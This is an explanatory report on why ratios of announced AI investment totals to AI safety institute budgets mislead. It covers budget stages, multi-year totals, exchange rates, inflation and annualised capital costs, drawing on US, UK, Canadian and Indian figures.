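# Comparing announced AI investment totals with annual AI safety budgets

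## What is being compared when an AI investment total is set beside a safety institute's budget?

Governments usually announce each public programme supporting their AI industries as one large sum, the headline total. Some also run a safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The UK has the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The US has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which began as the US AI Safety Institute and by October 2026 had taken a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). People normally quote a safety institute's funding for one year. The ratio of the headline total to that figure is easy to calculate but harder to interpret, because the two figures contain different things.

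*The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (2024), by the Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, compares private investment in AI with funding for the US safety institute. It counts at most $10 million for the institute in fiscal years 2024 and 2025, takes its investment data from the AI Index, Stanford University's yearly compilation of statistics, and concludes that US investment in safety "simply doesn't match its investment in advancement." The index has since put US private AI investment in 2024 at $109.1 billion, a figure that Communications of the ACM quotes in *Can EU's €200B 'InvestAI' Initiative Close Europe's AI Gap*. The gap ratio is the industrial figure divided by the safety figure, and dividing $109.1 billion by $10 million gives a gap ratio of 10,910.

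The ratio of 10,910 compares one calendar year of private investment with a government budget that, according to the Center, covered two fiscal years. Halving the budget to get a yearly figure doubles the ratio to about 21,800. However, FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the institute received $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, in which case the budget should not be halved. The ratio is much smaller if public spending replaces private investment. Stan (2026) reports in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* that federal agencies have committed over $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department effort to speed up scientific research with AI across 278 projects. That is over 500 times the institute's $10 million.

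A safety institute's budget and an AI investment total pay for different things. CAISI's staff assess new models under voluntary agreements with the companies that build them and also test foreign models, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. CAISI also writes evaluations and standards, according to the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff, examines leading models before their release and gives grants to outside researchers. An industrial programme pays mostly for infrastructure that such people might use. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, for example, covers public computing capacity for researchers and start-ups, a National Data Library, and "AI Growth Zones" meant to attract private data centres.

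### Four differences between the figures

A headline total may cover many years and a safety budget only one. In October 2026 the chip maker Nvidia announced $1 billion for the Genesis Mission's second phase over five years, an average of $200 million a year, according to *NVIDIA's $1 Billion Plan Aims To Supercharge America's AI Science Race* (Lilly, 2026). Sometimes the period isn't stated. The Center for AI Policy could find no duration for the EU's "initial budget" for AI safety, so it assumed five years. If it had assumed three, the EU's yearly figure would have been two-thirds higher.

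The financial instrument matters as much as the period. A grant costs the public its full amount, because the recipient keeps the money. A loan is mostly repaid, so it costs the government only the repayments it never receives and any discount on the interest. A guarantee, which is a promise to repay a lender if the borrower fails to, may never cost anything. If the government buys equity, it can later sell the shares at a profit or a loss. A tax credit lets a company keep money it would otherwise owe in tax. The US government has used most of these instruments for AI. The AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* lists direct investment in AI companies, tax credits for data centres, and backing for a $1 billion loan to restart the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which will power Microsoft's data centres. Adding that loan to a $1 billion grant produces a $2 billion headline total,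 even though the loan and the grant cost the public different amounts.

A US agency's budget authority is its legal power to commit federal money. For a loan or guarantee, it includes the credit subsidy cost, which is the expected lifetime cost to the government, but not the guaranteed debt itself (Government Accountability Office, 2005). A press release can instead use the face value, which is the full amount lent or guaranteed.

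An announced investment total can also include private money, but a safety institute's budget does not. The European Commission wants its InvestAI plan to "mobilize" €200 billion, of which a group of companies and investors has pledged €150 billion. DSIT, the UK's science and technology department, told a parliamentary committee that one research programme aims to draw in £1.5 billion of private spending with £500 million of public investment. A minister could accurately call this a £2 billion programme or a £500 million one. AI companies also spend money on safety, but the institute's budget doesn't include that spending. Comparing that budget with a total that includes private money therefore sets a whole sector against a single public office.

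The last difference is the budget stage, which is how far the money has travelled between a politician's promise and somebody's bank account.

### One programme at five sizes

In the US, the President first sends Congress a non-binding budget request. Congress can change the amounts, drop programmes and add others, as the White House's *Budget Concepts* (2026) explains. Congress usually then passes an authorization, a law that permits a programme and may cap its funding but provides no money. The money comes from an appropriation, which lets an agency commit a stated sum, usually for one year. The agency commits it by signing contracts or awarding grants. According to the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of legislation for Congress, an outlay occurs only when the agency pays.

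In an invented example, a President announces $10 billion for AI computing centres over five years, with $4 billion in federal grants and contracts and $6 billion from private companies. In the next budget, the President requests $800 million, the first year's share of the federal part. Congress authorizes up to $3 billion over the five years, then appropriates $400 million for the first year. The department signs contracts for all $400 million, but the builders bill as they work, and by the end of the year it has paid them $100 million.

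A journalist could report any of these sums and be right. An invented safety institute with an appropriation of $20 million for the same year gives these ratios:

| Budget stage | Sum for the programme | Period | Sum divided by $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | $10 billion | five years | 500 |
| Request | $800 million | one year | 40 |
| Authorization | $3 billion | five years | 150 |
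| Appropriation | $400 million | one year | 20 |
| Outlay | $100 million | one year | 5 |

Only the ratio of 20 compares one appropriation with another. The ratio of 5 is less rigorous than it looks, because it counts only the programme money that has left the Treasury but divides it by the institute's full appropriation. It is also low because construction has barely started. The other $300 million from the first year's contracts will be paid out later, whereas an institute that mainly pays salaries spends most of its money within the year.

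Real budgets show the same spread. CAISI sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026) lists $1,847.1 million for NIST as enacted for fiscal year 2026 and $853.9 million as requested for 2027. In April 2026 the columns for the House bill, the Senate bill and the enacted sum for 2027 were still empty. A claim that month that NIST's budget had fallen by 54 percent would have compared an enacted sum with a request. The Center for AI Policy's *Statement on President's FY25 Budget Request* similarly described a $65 million request for the Commerce Department to safeguard and promote AI as "allocated", and compared it with the billions going into AI development.

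An appropriation can also be late or be cut afterwards. Since 1977 Congress has enacted all its regular appropriations bills by the start of the fiscal year only three times, for 1989, 1995 and 1997, according to the White House. In other years it usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap that typically keeps agencies at the previous year's level. Congress can also rescind, or cancel, money it has already provided, as it did with $9.4 billion in 2025 at the President's request. Tax credits avoid most of these problems. Almost all US tax law comes from authorizing legislation, so a credit can run for years without an annual vote or appearing in any appropriation.

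An announced total for one programme also leaves out changes in funding for others, so total spending may not be rising. Kovac (2026) reports in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that, on the day of the $5 billion Genesis pledge, the White House's senior science adviser said overall federal research funding would decline in 2027. Liu (2026) reports in *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* that the National Science Foundation, which has funded AI research for decades, had about $8.8 billion in each of fiscal years 2025 and 2026, and that the President requested $4.0 billion for 2027.

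### Operating costs, capital costs and present value

Operating spending covers what an organisation uses up during the year, such as salaries, rent, electricity and hired computing time, while capital spending buys lasting assets such as buildings and supercomputers. Safety budgets are mostly operating money, and industrial totals include a good deal of capital. A safety institute can need capital too. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged CAISI with its own high-security computers, at $67–155 million a year to run and $155–275 million to set up. If all the setup money were spent in the first year, that year would cost $222–430 million, about three times as much as any later year.

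A safety institute can also use capital that isn't in its budget. UK AISI has £66 million per financial year and, listed separately, priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing, some of it in the AI Research Resource. The UK government counts the expansion of that resource as one of the results of its AI industrial plan. If the computers are counted only as industrial investment, the gap between AI investment and safety funding looks larger than it is. But it would also be wrong to count all of them toward the institute's budget, because researchers and companies share them.

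Payments in different years raise one more problem, since a dollar due in five years is worth less than a dollar today. Present value is the sum today that equals a later payment once interest is taken into account. At an interest rate of 4 percent:

- $100 million due in one year is worth 100 ÷ 1.04 = $96.2 million today.
- $100 million due in five years is worth 100 ÷ 1.04⁵ = $82.2 million today.

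The interest rate in this calculation is the discount rate. It has a modest effect on a grant programme lasting a few years. At 4 percent, five yearly payments of $100 million, starting a year from now, have a present value of $445 million instead of $500 million. For loans, the discount rate determines whether there is a cost at all. Suppose a government lends $100 million and expects a single repayment of $110 million in five years. At 4 percent, that repayment is worth only $90.4 million today, so the loan costs the public $9.6 million even though the government gets back more dollars than it lent. CBO explains that US law requires agencies to record loans in this way, using interest rates on Treasury securities as the discount rates.

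### The equivalent basis

The ratio of an AI investment total to a safety institute's budget has a clear meaning only when both figures measure public cost per year, at the same budget stage, in the same currency and adjusted for inflation to the same year's prices.

Converting the figures can widen the gap as well as narrow it. With the invented computing programme, removing the $6 billion of private money lowers the ratio from 500 to 200, spreading the rest over five years lowers it to 40, and replacing the request with the appropriation lowers it to 20. But if the companies that build the centres also claim $300 million a year in tax credits that the announcement left out, the yearly public cost is $700 million and the ratio rises to 35. If the institute's $20 million also covers two years, its yearly figure is $10 million and the ratio reaches 70.

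The safety figure also needs correcting in practice. A common figure for CAISI's funding in 2026 is $15 million, which Transformer breaks down into a $10 million appropriation and half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. The $5 billion for the Genesis Mission is 333 times the $15 million and 500 times the appropriation alone. Using money that Congress has only discussed lowers the ratio. A House bill would provide CAISI with $20 million a year, for a ratio of 250. FedScoop reports that the bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, offered and then withdrew an amendment for $100 million, which would have lowered the ratio to 50.

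## What do the published safety institute figures measure?

Published figures for CAISI's yearly funding run from $10 million to $100 million. They come from different budget stages, and one adds a loan to an appropriation.

| Figure | What it is | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $10 million | Congress's ceiling for CAISI, within its funding for AI at NIST | fiscal 2026 |
| $11.0 million | NIST's own starting level for its 2027 request | one year |
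| $15 million | the 2026 appropriation plus half of a two-year loan | fiscal 2026 |
| $27 million or $28.0 million | the President's budget request | fiscal 2027 |
| $20 million | authorization in a House bill, H.R. 9363 | each year, 2027 to 2032 |
| $100 million | withdrawn amendment to the same bill | each year |

### The money for 2026

The $10 million comes from the joint explanatory statement, in which House and Senate negotiators set out how agencies should use the money in an appropriations act. According to the passage quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, Congress directed "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI research and measurement work, including "up to" $10 million to expand that work through CAISI. NIST could therefore give CAISI less than $10 million and still follow the instruction.

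Descriptions of CAISI's funding often omit the words "up to" before the $10 million figure. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) includes them, but FedScoop reports that CAISI "received" $10 million. In a letter to House appropriators with 25 other organisations, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) described the sum as "allocated" to CAISI.

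Some of NIST's other AI work could arguably count as safety spending too. The Institute for Progress (IFP) notes that CAISI's duties now overlap heavily with the AI work of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. Counting all of NIST's AI work would raise the safety figure to at least $55 million, five and a half times CAISI's ceiling, but it would overstate safety spending because that sum also pays for general benchmarks and measurement research.

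The amount NIST commits each year also differs from the amount it receives. According to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, its AI work was appropriated $51.0 million in 2025, of which NIST committed $38.2 million. For 2026, it was appropriated $56.0 million and NIST planned to commit $70.0 million, using money left over from earlier years. The table with these figures doesn't separate CAISI from NIST's other AI work.

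The $15 million is IFP's estimate of CAISI's operating budget. It includes $5 million of a loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to federal agencies' technology. IFP splits the loan evenly over two years. It acknowledges that the loan was mainly for helping federal agencies adopt AI safely, a narrower purpose than CAISI's present job, but counts it because the work is similar. NIST's accounts list a $4.3 million transfer for IT modernization in 2025 from the General Services Administration, which houses the fund, and no such transfer for 2026. If that transfer was part of the loan, CAISI didn't receive the money in two equal halves.

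The loan covered only 2025 and 2026. Unless something replaces it, CAISI's operating budget drops from $15 million to $10 million in fiscal 2027 even if Congress renews the appropriation in full.

### The request for 2027

In its submission to Congress, NIST asked for $16 million for CAISI on top of an "existing base" of $11 million, for a total of $27 million. Two months later, Gates and Szakal (2026) gave the new level as $28.0 million in *NIST Budget Update*. Gates directs NIST's budget office, so both figures come from the same agency and describe the same request.

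The difference seems to be an adjustment for inflation. The President requested $73.0 million for all of NIST's AI work, which is $17.0 million more than the 2026 appropriation of $56.0 million. The submission measures the increase from NIST's "2027 base", which is the 2026 appropriation plus $0.95 million for rising costs, so its increase is $16.05 million. Gates and Szakal measure the increase from the appropriation and attribute all of it to CAISI.

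Although NIST doesn't say so, the same adjustment might explain why it starts from $11 million when Congress set a ceiling of $10 million. If NIST assigned the whole $0.95 million to CAISI, $10 million would become $10.95 million. The $28.0 million would then include the adjustment twice, and $27 million would be the better figure.

The starting point has a larger effect on claims about growth. The increase to $27 million is 170 percent from $10 million, 145 percent from $11 million and 80 percent from $15 million.

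NIST would spend $11 million of the increase on rapid testing of new AI systems and $5 million on research and published evaluations of the most advanced models. It would add 34 positions but budgets for only 25 full-time staff in the first year because it expects some posts to be vacant for part of that year. NIST expects to publish eight evaluation reports in 2027 with the extra money and four without it. IFP estimates that a minimal version of CAISI would cost $26 million a year, close to the request, and a fully equipped one $84 million.

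A budget request can be a poor guide to what an institute receives. In March 2024 the Biden administration requested $65 million for AI work at the Commerce Department, NIST's parent agency. *Highlights for Responsible AI from the Biden Administration's FY2025 Budget Proposal* (Kraprayoon, Anderson-Samways and colleagues) explains that the money would let Commerce carry out central parts of the executive order on AI, including setting up the safety institute. FedScoop reported that the institute received $10 million that year.

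The $65 million request covered the department's AI duties as a whole, so it doesn't follow that Congress gave the institute 15 percent of what it asked for. NIST's full AI appropriation of $51.0 million isn't directly comparable with the request either, because it includes research unrelated to the order. Congress also never decided 2025 funding programme by programme, because it passed a continuing resolution for the full year.

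### What Congress has done about 2027

H.R. 9363 would write CAISI into law and authorize $20 million a year for six years, but it would not provide the money. Its supporters could still announce it as a $120 million bill. The yearly sum is lower than the $27 million the President requested. Transformer attributes the low figure to a House rule that bars bills from authorizing more for an agency than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, currently $20 million for CAISI.

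Reports differ on whether anyone formally proposed the $100 million. Transformer, citing two unnamed sources, reports that the rule stopped amendments before they were introduced. Roll Call, whose account is more specific, and FedScoop both report that Representative Obernolte offered the amendment and then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know how much CAISI needed. In both versions, the bill left the committee with $20 million.

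The money depends on the annual appropriations bill for Commerce, Justice and Science. The House Appropriations Committee approved its version by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May 2026, according to the committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). Gates and Szakal put NIST's total in that bill at $1,299.8 million, or $1,025.2 million without the local projects that members of Congress request. The Senate committee published its text on 12 November. Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* lists $1.1 billion for NIST.

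Neither Gates and Szakal nor the Senate Republicans' summary gives an amount for CAISI. Congress put the 2026 amount in the explanatory statement and may do the same for 2027. The totals for NIST, CAISI's parent agency, can't be used to work out CAISI's funding, because the two don't have to rise or fall together. For example, the President's request would cut NIST by more than half while more than doubling CAISI.

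Congress had passed none of its regular 2027 appropriations bills when the fiscal year began on 1 October. A continuing resolution signed on 2 September funds the government until 11 December. It keeps military construction funding largely at 2026 levels, according to a Congressional Research Service analysis cited in The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). If CAISI is funded on similar terms, its rate is still $10 million a year, or about $2 million for the 72 days from 1 October to 11 December.

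A second stopgap looked possible in the second half of November. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* described funding levels as still under negotiation on 19 November. Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF* reported that the White House had already sent Congress the exceptions it wanted in the next stopgap. Until Congress passes a full-year act, any figure for CAISI's 2027 budget is a request, a proposal or an extension of the 2026 level.

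### UK AISI's four-year plan

The UK figures are easier to follow because one department sets them several years ahead. In October 2025, DSIT (2025) published its research budgets up to 2029/30, including £66 million for UK AISI in 2025/26 and £60 million a year for the four years after that (£240 million in total). The £66 million a year that UK AISI quotes therefore matches only the first year, which ended in March 2026.

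DSIT says in a footnote that the money "reflects planned activity to maintain current operations". It doesn't explain why the same operations should cost £6 million less in 2026/27. The 2025/26 figure may have included one-off costs, or DSIT may expect savings.

Because the £60 million stays fixed for four years, inflation reduces what it can buy. To express a later year's budget in 2025/26 prices, divide it by 1.02 for each year that has passed, assuming inflation of 2 percent:

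| Financial year | Budget | In 2025/26 prices | Change from 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | £66 million | £66.0 million | |
| 2026/27 | £60 million | £58.8 million | −10.9% |
| 2027/28 | £60 million | £57.7 million | −12.6% |
| 2028/29 | £60 million | £56.5 million | −14.3% |
| 2029/30 | £60 million | £55.4 million | −16.0% |

The cut from £66 million to £60 million is 9.1 percent, which is more than half of the 16 percent fall. Inflation accounts for the rest. Over the four years, UK AISI gets £228.5 million in 2025/26 prices, but would need £264 million to stay at £66 million a year in real terms. DSIT's whole research budget grows in real terms over the same period.

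DSIT calls these planned sums "a guide" and says it may move money between years or away from programmes that underspend. Even so, UK AISI has an indication of its funding until March 2030, while CAISI has no firm funding beyond 11 December 2026.

### Pounds, dollars and "almost six times"

Transformer puts CAISI's funding at about $15 million and reports that UK AISI has "almost six times" as much, but gives no exchange rate. If UK AISI has £66 million and a pound is worth $1.35, its funding is $89.1 million, or 5.9 times CAISI's. Kraprayoon and colleagues, writing in 2024, converted £100 million to $126 million, and at that rate the ratio is 5.5.

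A market exchange rate is the number of dollars a pound can be exchanged for. A purchasing-power rate is the number of dollars needed in the US to buy what a pound buys in Britain. The purchasing-power rate is usually higher because British prices are generally lower. Each cell in the table below is UK AISI's budget divided by CAISI's, using $1.35 as the market rate and $1.45 as an illustrative purchasing-power rate.

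| CAISI figure | £66 million at $1.35 | £66 million at $1.45 | £60 million at $1.35 | £60 million at $1.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million (2026 ceiling) | 8.9 | 9.6 | 8.1 | 8.7 |
| $15 million (with loan) | 5.9 | 6.4 | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| $27 million (2027 request) | 3.3 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

The ratio depends far more on the choice of CAISI figure than on the exchange rate. Using the $10 million appropriation instead of $15 million raises the ratio from 5.9 to 8.9, while switching from the market rate to the purchasing-power rate raises it only to 6.4. If Congress granted the whole 2027 request, the ratio would fall to about 3.

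Neither exchange rate is right for an entire institute. The purchasing-power rate is better for salaries, because staff spend their money locally, while the market rate is better for AI chips and rented computing time, which sell at similar dollar prices around the world. Even for salaries, a purchasing-power rate for the whole economy may be misleading, because AI researchers' pay can differ between the two countries by more than grocery prices do.

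The budget years don't match either. The US fiscal year 2026 ran from October 2025 to September 2026, so it overlapped with six months of the UK's 2025/26 and six months of 2026/27. The average of the two UK budgets is £63 million, which is 5.7 times the $15 million at the market exchange rate. "Almost six times" is therefore a fair description of the US fiscal year that has just ended, provided the loan counts as CAISI's money.

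Transformer also reports that UK AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff. Together the two ratios imply that UK AISI has less than twice as much money per employee as CAISI. UK AISI passes some of the extra money on as grants.

### Comparing totals across countries

Kraprayoon and colleagues wrote in 2024 that UK AISI's initial £100 million was more than ten times the roughly $10 million its US counterpart had. The £100 million was for launching the institute, with no period stated. The Center for AI Policy's cross-country table also compares sums without matching their periods. It lists the total funding each government had announced so far, which covers two fiscal years for the US and an assumed five for the EU. A ranking by such totals partly reflects how far ahead each government announces its spending.

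The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the most capable AI models, has safety staff, but they have no institute budget of their own. The EU therefore has no yearly figure equivalent to CAISI's $10 million or UK AISI's £60 million.

Updating the Center's table would increase the distortion. DSIT's plan would add £240 million to the UK total, about $324 million at $1.35 to the pound, even though UK AISI's yearly budget was about to fall. Congress funds CAISI one year at a time, so the latest appropriation would add at most $10 million to the US total. The UK's addition would be 32 times the US one, although its yearly budget is only 8.1 times as large.

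## What changes when multi-year totals and capital costs are turned into annual sums?

The simplest way to turn a multi-year total into a yearly sum is to divide it by the number of years it covers, so a £2 billion programme lasting four years costs an average of £500 million a year. This works well if spending is fairly even, prices are stable and every part of the programme runs for the same years. Many programmes fail at least one of these conditions, and some totals also include the safety funding they are being compared with. Computers and buildings need a different method because they usually outlast the budget that pays for them.

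### The UK's £2 billion

In June 2025 the UK government announced £2 billion for AI, about 30 times UK AISI's £66 million budget for 2025-26. But HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) gives the period for the £2 billion as the four financial years from 2026-27 to 2029-30, which don't include 2025-26. UK AISI's budget for each of those four years is £60 million, or £240 million in total.

The £240 million is also part of the £2 billion. HM Treasury lists it among the items the £2 billion pays for, and Civil Service World's *Spending Review* (2025) describes it the same way. Leaving it in the industrial figure would count it on both sides of the comparison.

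| Calculation | Industrial figure | Safety figure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full total, UK AISI's 2025/26 budget | £2,000 million | £66 million | 30.3 |
| Full total, one year from the right period | £2,000 million | £60 million | 33.3 |
| Four years on both sides | £2,000 million | £240 million | 8.3 |
| Four years, safety money removed from the total | £1,760 million | £240 million | 7.3 |
| The same, per year | £440 million | £60 million | 7.3 |

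Matching the periods has by far the largest effect, because it divides the ratio by four. Subtracting the safety budget from the total lowers the ratio by exactly 1, as it would in any country where that budget is part of the total. This matters for a ratio of 8 but hardly at all for one in the hundreds. The Treasury elsewhere calls the sum "over £2 billion", so the result of 7.3 may be slightly low. Each extra £100 million would add about 0.4.

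The Treasury set capital budgets up to 2029-30 but day-to-day budgets only up to 2028-29, so any part of the £2 billion that comes from day-to-day budgets may cover only three years. If all the money except UK AISI's ended after three years, the industrial side would cost £587 million a year until then and the ratio would be 9.8.

That case is extreme because the largest items look like capital. Osborne Clarke's *Government to invest over £2 billion in the UK's AI ecosystem* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists about £1 billion for public computing and up to £500 million for the Sovereign AI Unit, which will back British AI companies. If only the remaining £260 million stopped after three years, the ratio in those years would be 7.7.

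Adding up a programme from its parts can easily count the same money twice. Osborne Clarke lists a £25 million scheme to bring leading AI researchers to the UK and a £5 million expansion of another fellowship, but the Sovereign AI Unit's £500 million already covers both. The Treasury separately lists up to £750 million for a supercomputer at Edinburgh University, and including it would raise the ratio from 7.3 to 10.5.

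The government also uses "£2 billion" for its planned investment in computing. In its UK Compute Roadmap, DSIT promises "up to £2 billion of investment over the coming years", and the government's progress report on the AI Opportunities Action Plan mentions £2 billion to expand computing capacity. If Osborne Clarke is right that computing gets about £1 billion of the Spending Review's AI money, this second total must include money from elsewhere. Subtracting UK AISI's £240 million from it would be a mistake, because the institute's budget is not computing investment.

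### India and Canada, where the periods already match

Annualising leaves the ratio of total to safety spending unchanged when both figures cover the same years. India's AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission, is an example. *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024), a written answer to Parliament from India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, lists a budget of ₹10,371.92 crore over five years (a crore is 10 million), including ₹20.46 crore for "Safe & Trusted AI". The total is 507 times the safety budget, or 506 times if the safety money is excluded from the total. Dividing both figures by five gives ₹2,074 crore and ₹4.09 crore a year, and the ratio is still 507.

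The "Safe & Trusted AI" line pays for research projects and guidelines and isn't the budget of a safety institute. By December 2024 the ministry had selected eight projects on subjects such as reducing bias, protecting privacy and auditing algorithms. The ratio of 507 therefore reflects how India divided one programme. The same table lists ₹102.69 crore for overheads and contingency, five times as much as for safety.

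Canada's package of 2024 does include a safety institute. Government of Canada's *Budget 2024* (2024) announces C$2.4 billion for AI and lists four items:

- C$2 billion over five years for computing
- C$200 million over five years for start-ups and AI adoption
- C$100 million over five years to help smaller businesses use AI
- C$50 million over four years for workers whose jobs AI may affect

These add up to C$2.35 billion. The C$50 million for a safety institute, also over five years, is part of the C$2.4 billion, although it appears in a separate part of the budget. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the department that houses the institute, includes it in a list of five items that add up to exactly C$2.4 billion, and the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) calls it "one component" of that total. The ratio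 is therefore C$2.35 billion divided by C$50 million, or 47.

A broader definition of safety spending would lower Canada's ratio a little. The Prime Minister of Canada (2024) announced C$5.1 million alongside the institute's money to help enforce a proposed AI law. Adding that to safety spending gives a ratio of 43. The budget provides this money for 2025-26 only, so it is not a yearly sum.

Annualising only the safety budget makes the ratio too large by a factor equal to the number of years the budget covers. For example, Canada's institute has an average budget of C$10 million a year, and dividing the full C$2.35 billion industrial total by that gives 235. Annualising only the industrial total makes the ratio too small by the same factor. All the ratios below exclude safety money from the industrial total.

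| Country | Period | Both sides over the same period | Only the safety side annualised | Only the industrial side annualised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | four years | 7.3 | 29 | 1.8 |
| Canada | five years | 47 | 235 | 9.4 |
| India | five years | 506 | 2,530 | 101 |

A comparison that annualises only safety spending makes countries with long investment plans look worse than countries with short ones, because the error grows with the length of the programme.

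### Uneven spending and inflation

A government's spending in a given year can be far from its annual average. According to The Logic's *Federal budget pushes businesses, pension funds to bet on innovating at home* (2024), Canada planned to spend C$1.6 billion of its money for computing, AI development and adoption in the last two of the five years. If that is part of the C$2.3 billion for computing, start-ups and business adoption, C$700 million is left for the first three years. Spending would then be about C$233 million a year in the first three years and C$800 million a year in the last two. The ratio of this spending to the institute's C$10 million a year would be about 23 in the first three years and 80 in the last two, compared with an average of 46.

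The institute's spending is probably uneven too. The government launched it in November 2024, more than seven months into the first financial year, so it is very unlikely to have needed a full C$10 million by the following March.

India's spending started even more slowly. Outlook Business' *IndiaAI Mission Sees Rs 2,000 Crore Allocation in Union Budget* reports that the government first budgeted ₹552 crore for 2024-25, cut that to ₹173 crore, and then budgeted ₹2,000 crore for the following year. An even split of the total over five years would be ₹2,074 crore a year, which is close to the second year's budget but twelve times the first year's revised figure. Even if the mission spent the ₹173 crore and the ₹2,000 crore in full, it would have ₹8,199 crore left for the last three years, or ₹2,733 crore a year. In December 2025 India's Press Information Bureau still gave the original total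 and five-year period.

Big purchases cause some of this unevenness. The UK's weather service, the Met Office, has a research budget of between £327 million and £347 million in three of the four years from 2026/27, but £456 million in 2027/28. DSIT attributes the increase to a payment due under the contract for a new supercomputer. An average of £367 million would be too high for three of the years and much too low for 2027/28. UK AISI's budget is £60 million every year, so its average is exact.

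Where a government publishes yearly figures, the best comparison uses them instead of an average. The Treasury gives the £2 billion for AI only as a total for the whole period, so 7.3 is a four-year average and may be wrong for every individual year.

Inflation has a much smaller effect on the ratio, provided both sides cover the same years. If prices rise by 2 percent a year and the UK spends its £1.76 billion evenly, the industrial total is worth £1,675 million in 2025/26 prices. UK AISI's £240 million is worth £228.5 million, and the ratio stays at 7.3. If the government instead spends £200 million, £300 million, £500 million and £760 million in successive years, the total is worth £1,658 million because later pounds buy less, but the ratio still rounds to 7.3. Inflation matters more when comparing a future average with this year's budget, because only one of the two figures has lost value.

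### The annual cost of a machine

A supercomputer may run for years after the government has paid for it. Charging the full price to the year of purchase makes that year look expensive and the later years look free. Dividing the price by the length of the budget period is also wrong, because a four-year budget can buy a machine that lasts six years.

The usual solution is the equivalent annual cost, which is the fixed yearly payment whose present value over the machine's working life equals its price. With a discount rate *r* and a life of *n* years:

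annual cost = price × *r* ÷ (1 − (1 + *r*)⁻ⁿ)

Take an invented machine that costs £750 million, lasts six years and has no resale value. At a discount rate of 3.5 percent:

1. 1.035⁶ = 1.2293, and 1 ÷ 1.2293 = 0.8135.
2. 1 − 0.8135 = 0.1865.
3. 0.035 ÷ 0.1865 = 0.1877.
4. £750 million × 0.1877 = £140.8 million a year.

The annual sum of £140.8 million is more than £125 million, the price divided by six, because it includes a charge for the money tied up in the machine. The calculation treats the price as a loan that the government repays to itself. Each year's payment covers 3.5 percent interest on the outstanding balance, and the rest reduces the balance.

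| Year | Balance at start (£ million) | 3.5% charge | Reduction in balance | Balance at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 750.0 | 26.2 | 114.5 | 635.5 |
| 2 | 635.5 | 22.2 | 118.5 | 517.0 |
| 3 | 517.0 | 18.1 | 122.7 | 394.3 |
| 4 | 394.3 | 13.8 | 126.9 | 267.4 |
| 5 | 267.4 | 9.4 | 131.4 | 136.0 |
| 6 | 136.0 | 4.8 | 136.0 | 0.0 |

The 3.5 percent comes from HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* for officials on comparing costs and benefits that fall in different years. It is a real rate, which excludes inflation, so the £140.8 million is in the prices of the year of purchase.

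HM Treasury's *Findings and Recommendations Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026) divides the rate into three parts. The first, 0.5 percent, reflects people's preference for having things sooner. The second, 2 percent, is included because the Treasury expects consumption per person to grow by that much each year, and an extra pound is worth less to richer people. The third, 1 percent, allows for catastrophic and systemic risks. HM Treasury's *Green Book Discount Rate Review 2026* (2026) reports that several stakeholders raised concerns about the Treasury's approach to discounting during an earlier review in 2025.

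For a computer, the rate matters less than the assumed life. The table shows the annual cost, in millions of pounds, of the same £750 million machine.

| Working life | 2% | 3.5% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four years | 197 | 204 | 212 |
| Six years | 134 | 141 | 148 |
| Eight years | 102 | 109 | 116 |

Raising the rate from 2 to 5 percent adds £14 million a year to the cost of the six-year machine. Shortening its life to four years adds £63 million a year. The life is partly a matter of judgement, because a computer can still work long after newer ones have made it uncompetitive for AI research.

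Owning a computer also means paying for electricity, maintenance and staff. If these cost £50 million a year for the invented machine, its full annual cost is about £191 million. A headline total that covers only the purchase leaves out these running costs. The ratio of the machine's cost to a £60 million annual safety budget is 12.5 using the purchase price, 2.3 using the annual cost of the purchase, and 3.2 with running costs included.

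Applying this method to a real programme requires first separating capital costs from other spending. In Canada, up to C$1 billion of the computing money is for public supercomputers and a smaller secure facility, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada to drive billions in investments to build domestic AI compute capacity* (2024). Up to C$300 million is to help Canadian innovators and businesses buy computing resources. If they mostly buy computing time, which is used up straight away, only the C$1 billion needs converting to an annual sum.

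If everything the C$1 billion buys lasts six years, the annual cost at 3.5 percent is C$188 million, close to the C$200 million that comes from dividing by the programme's five years. If C$200 million of the total paid for buildings that last 30 years, the annual cost would fall to C$161 million. Dividing by the programme's length is therefore a fair approximation for computers, but it gives a figure that is much too high for buildings.

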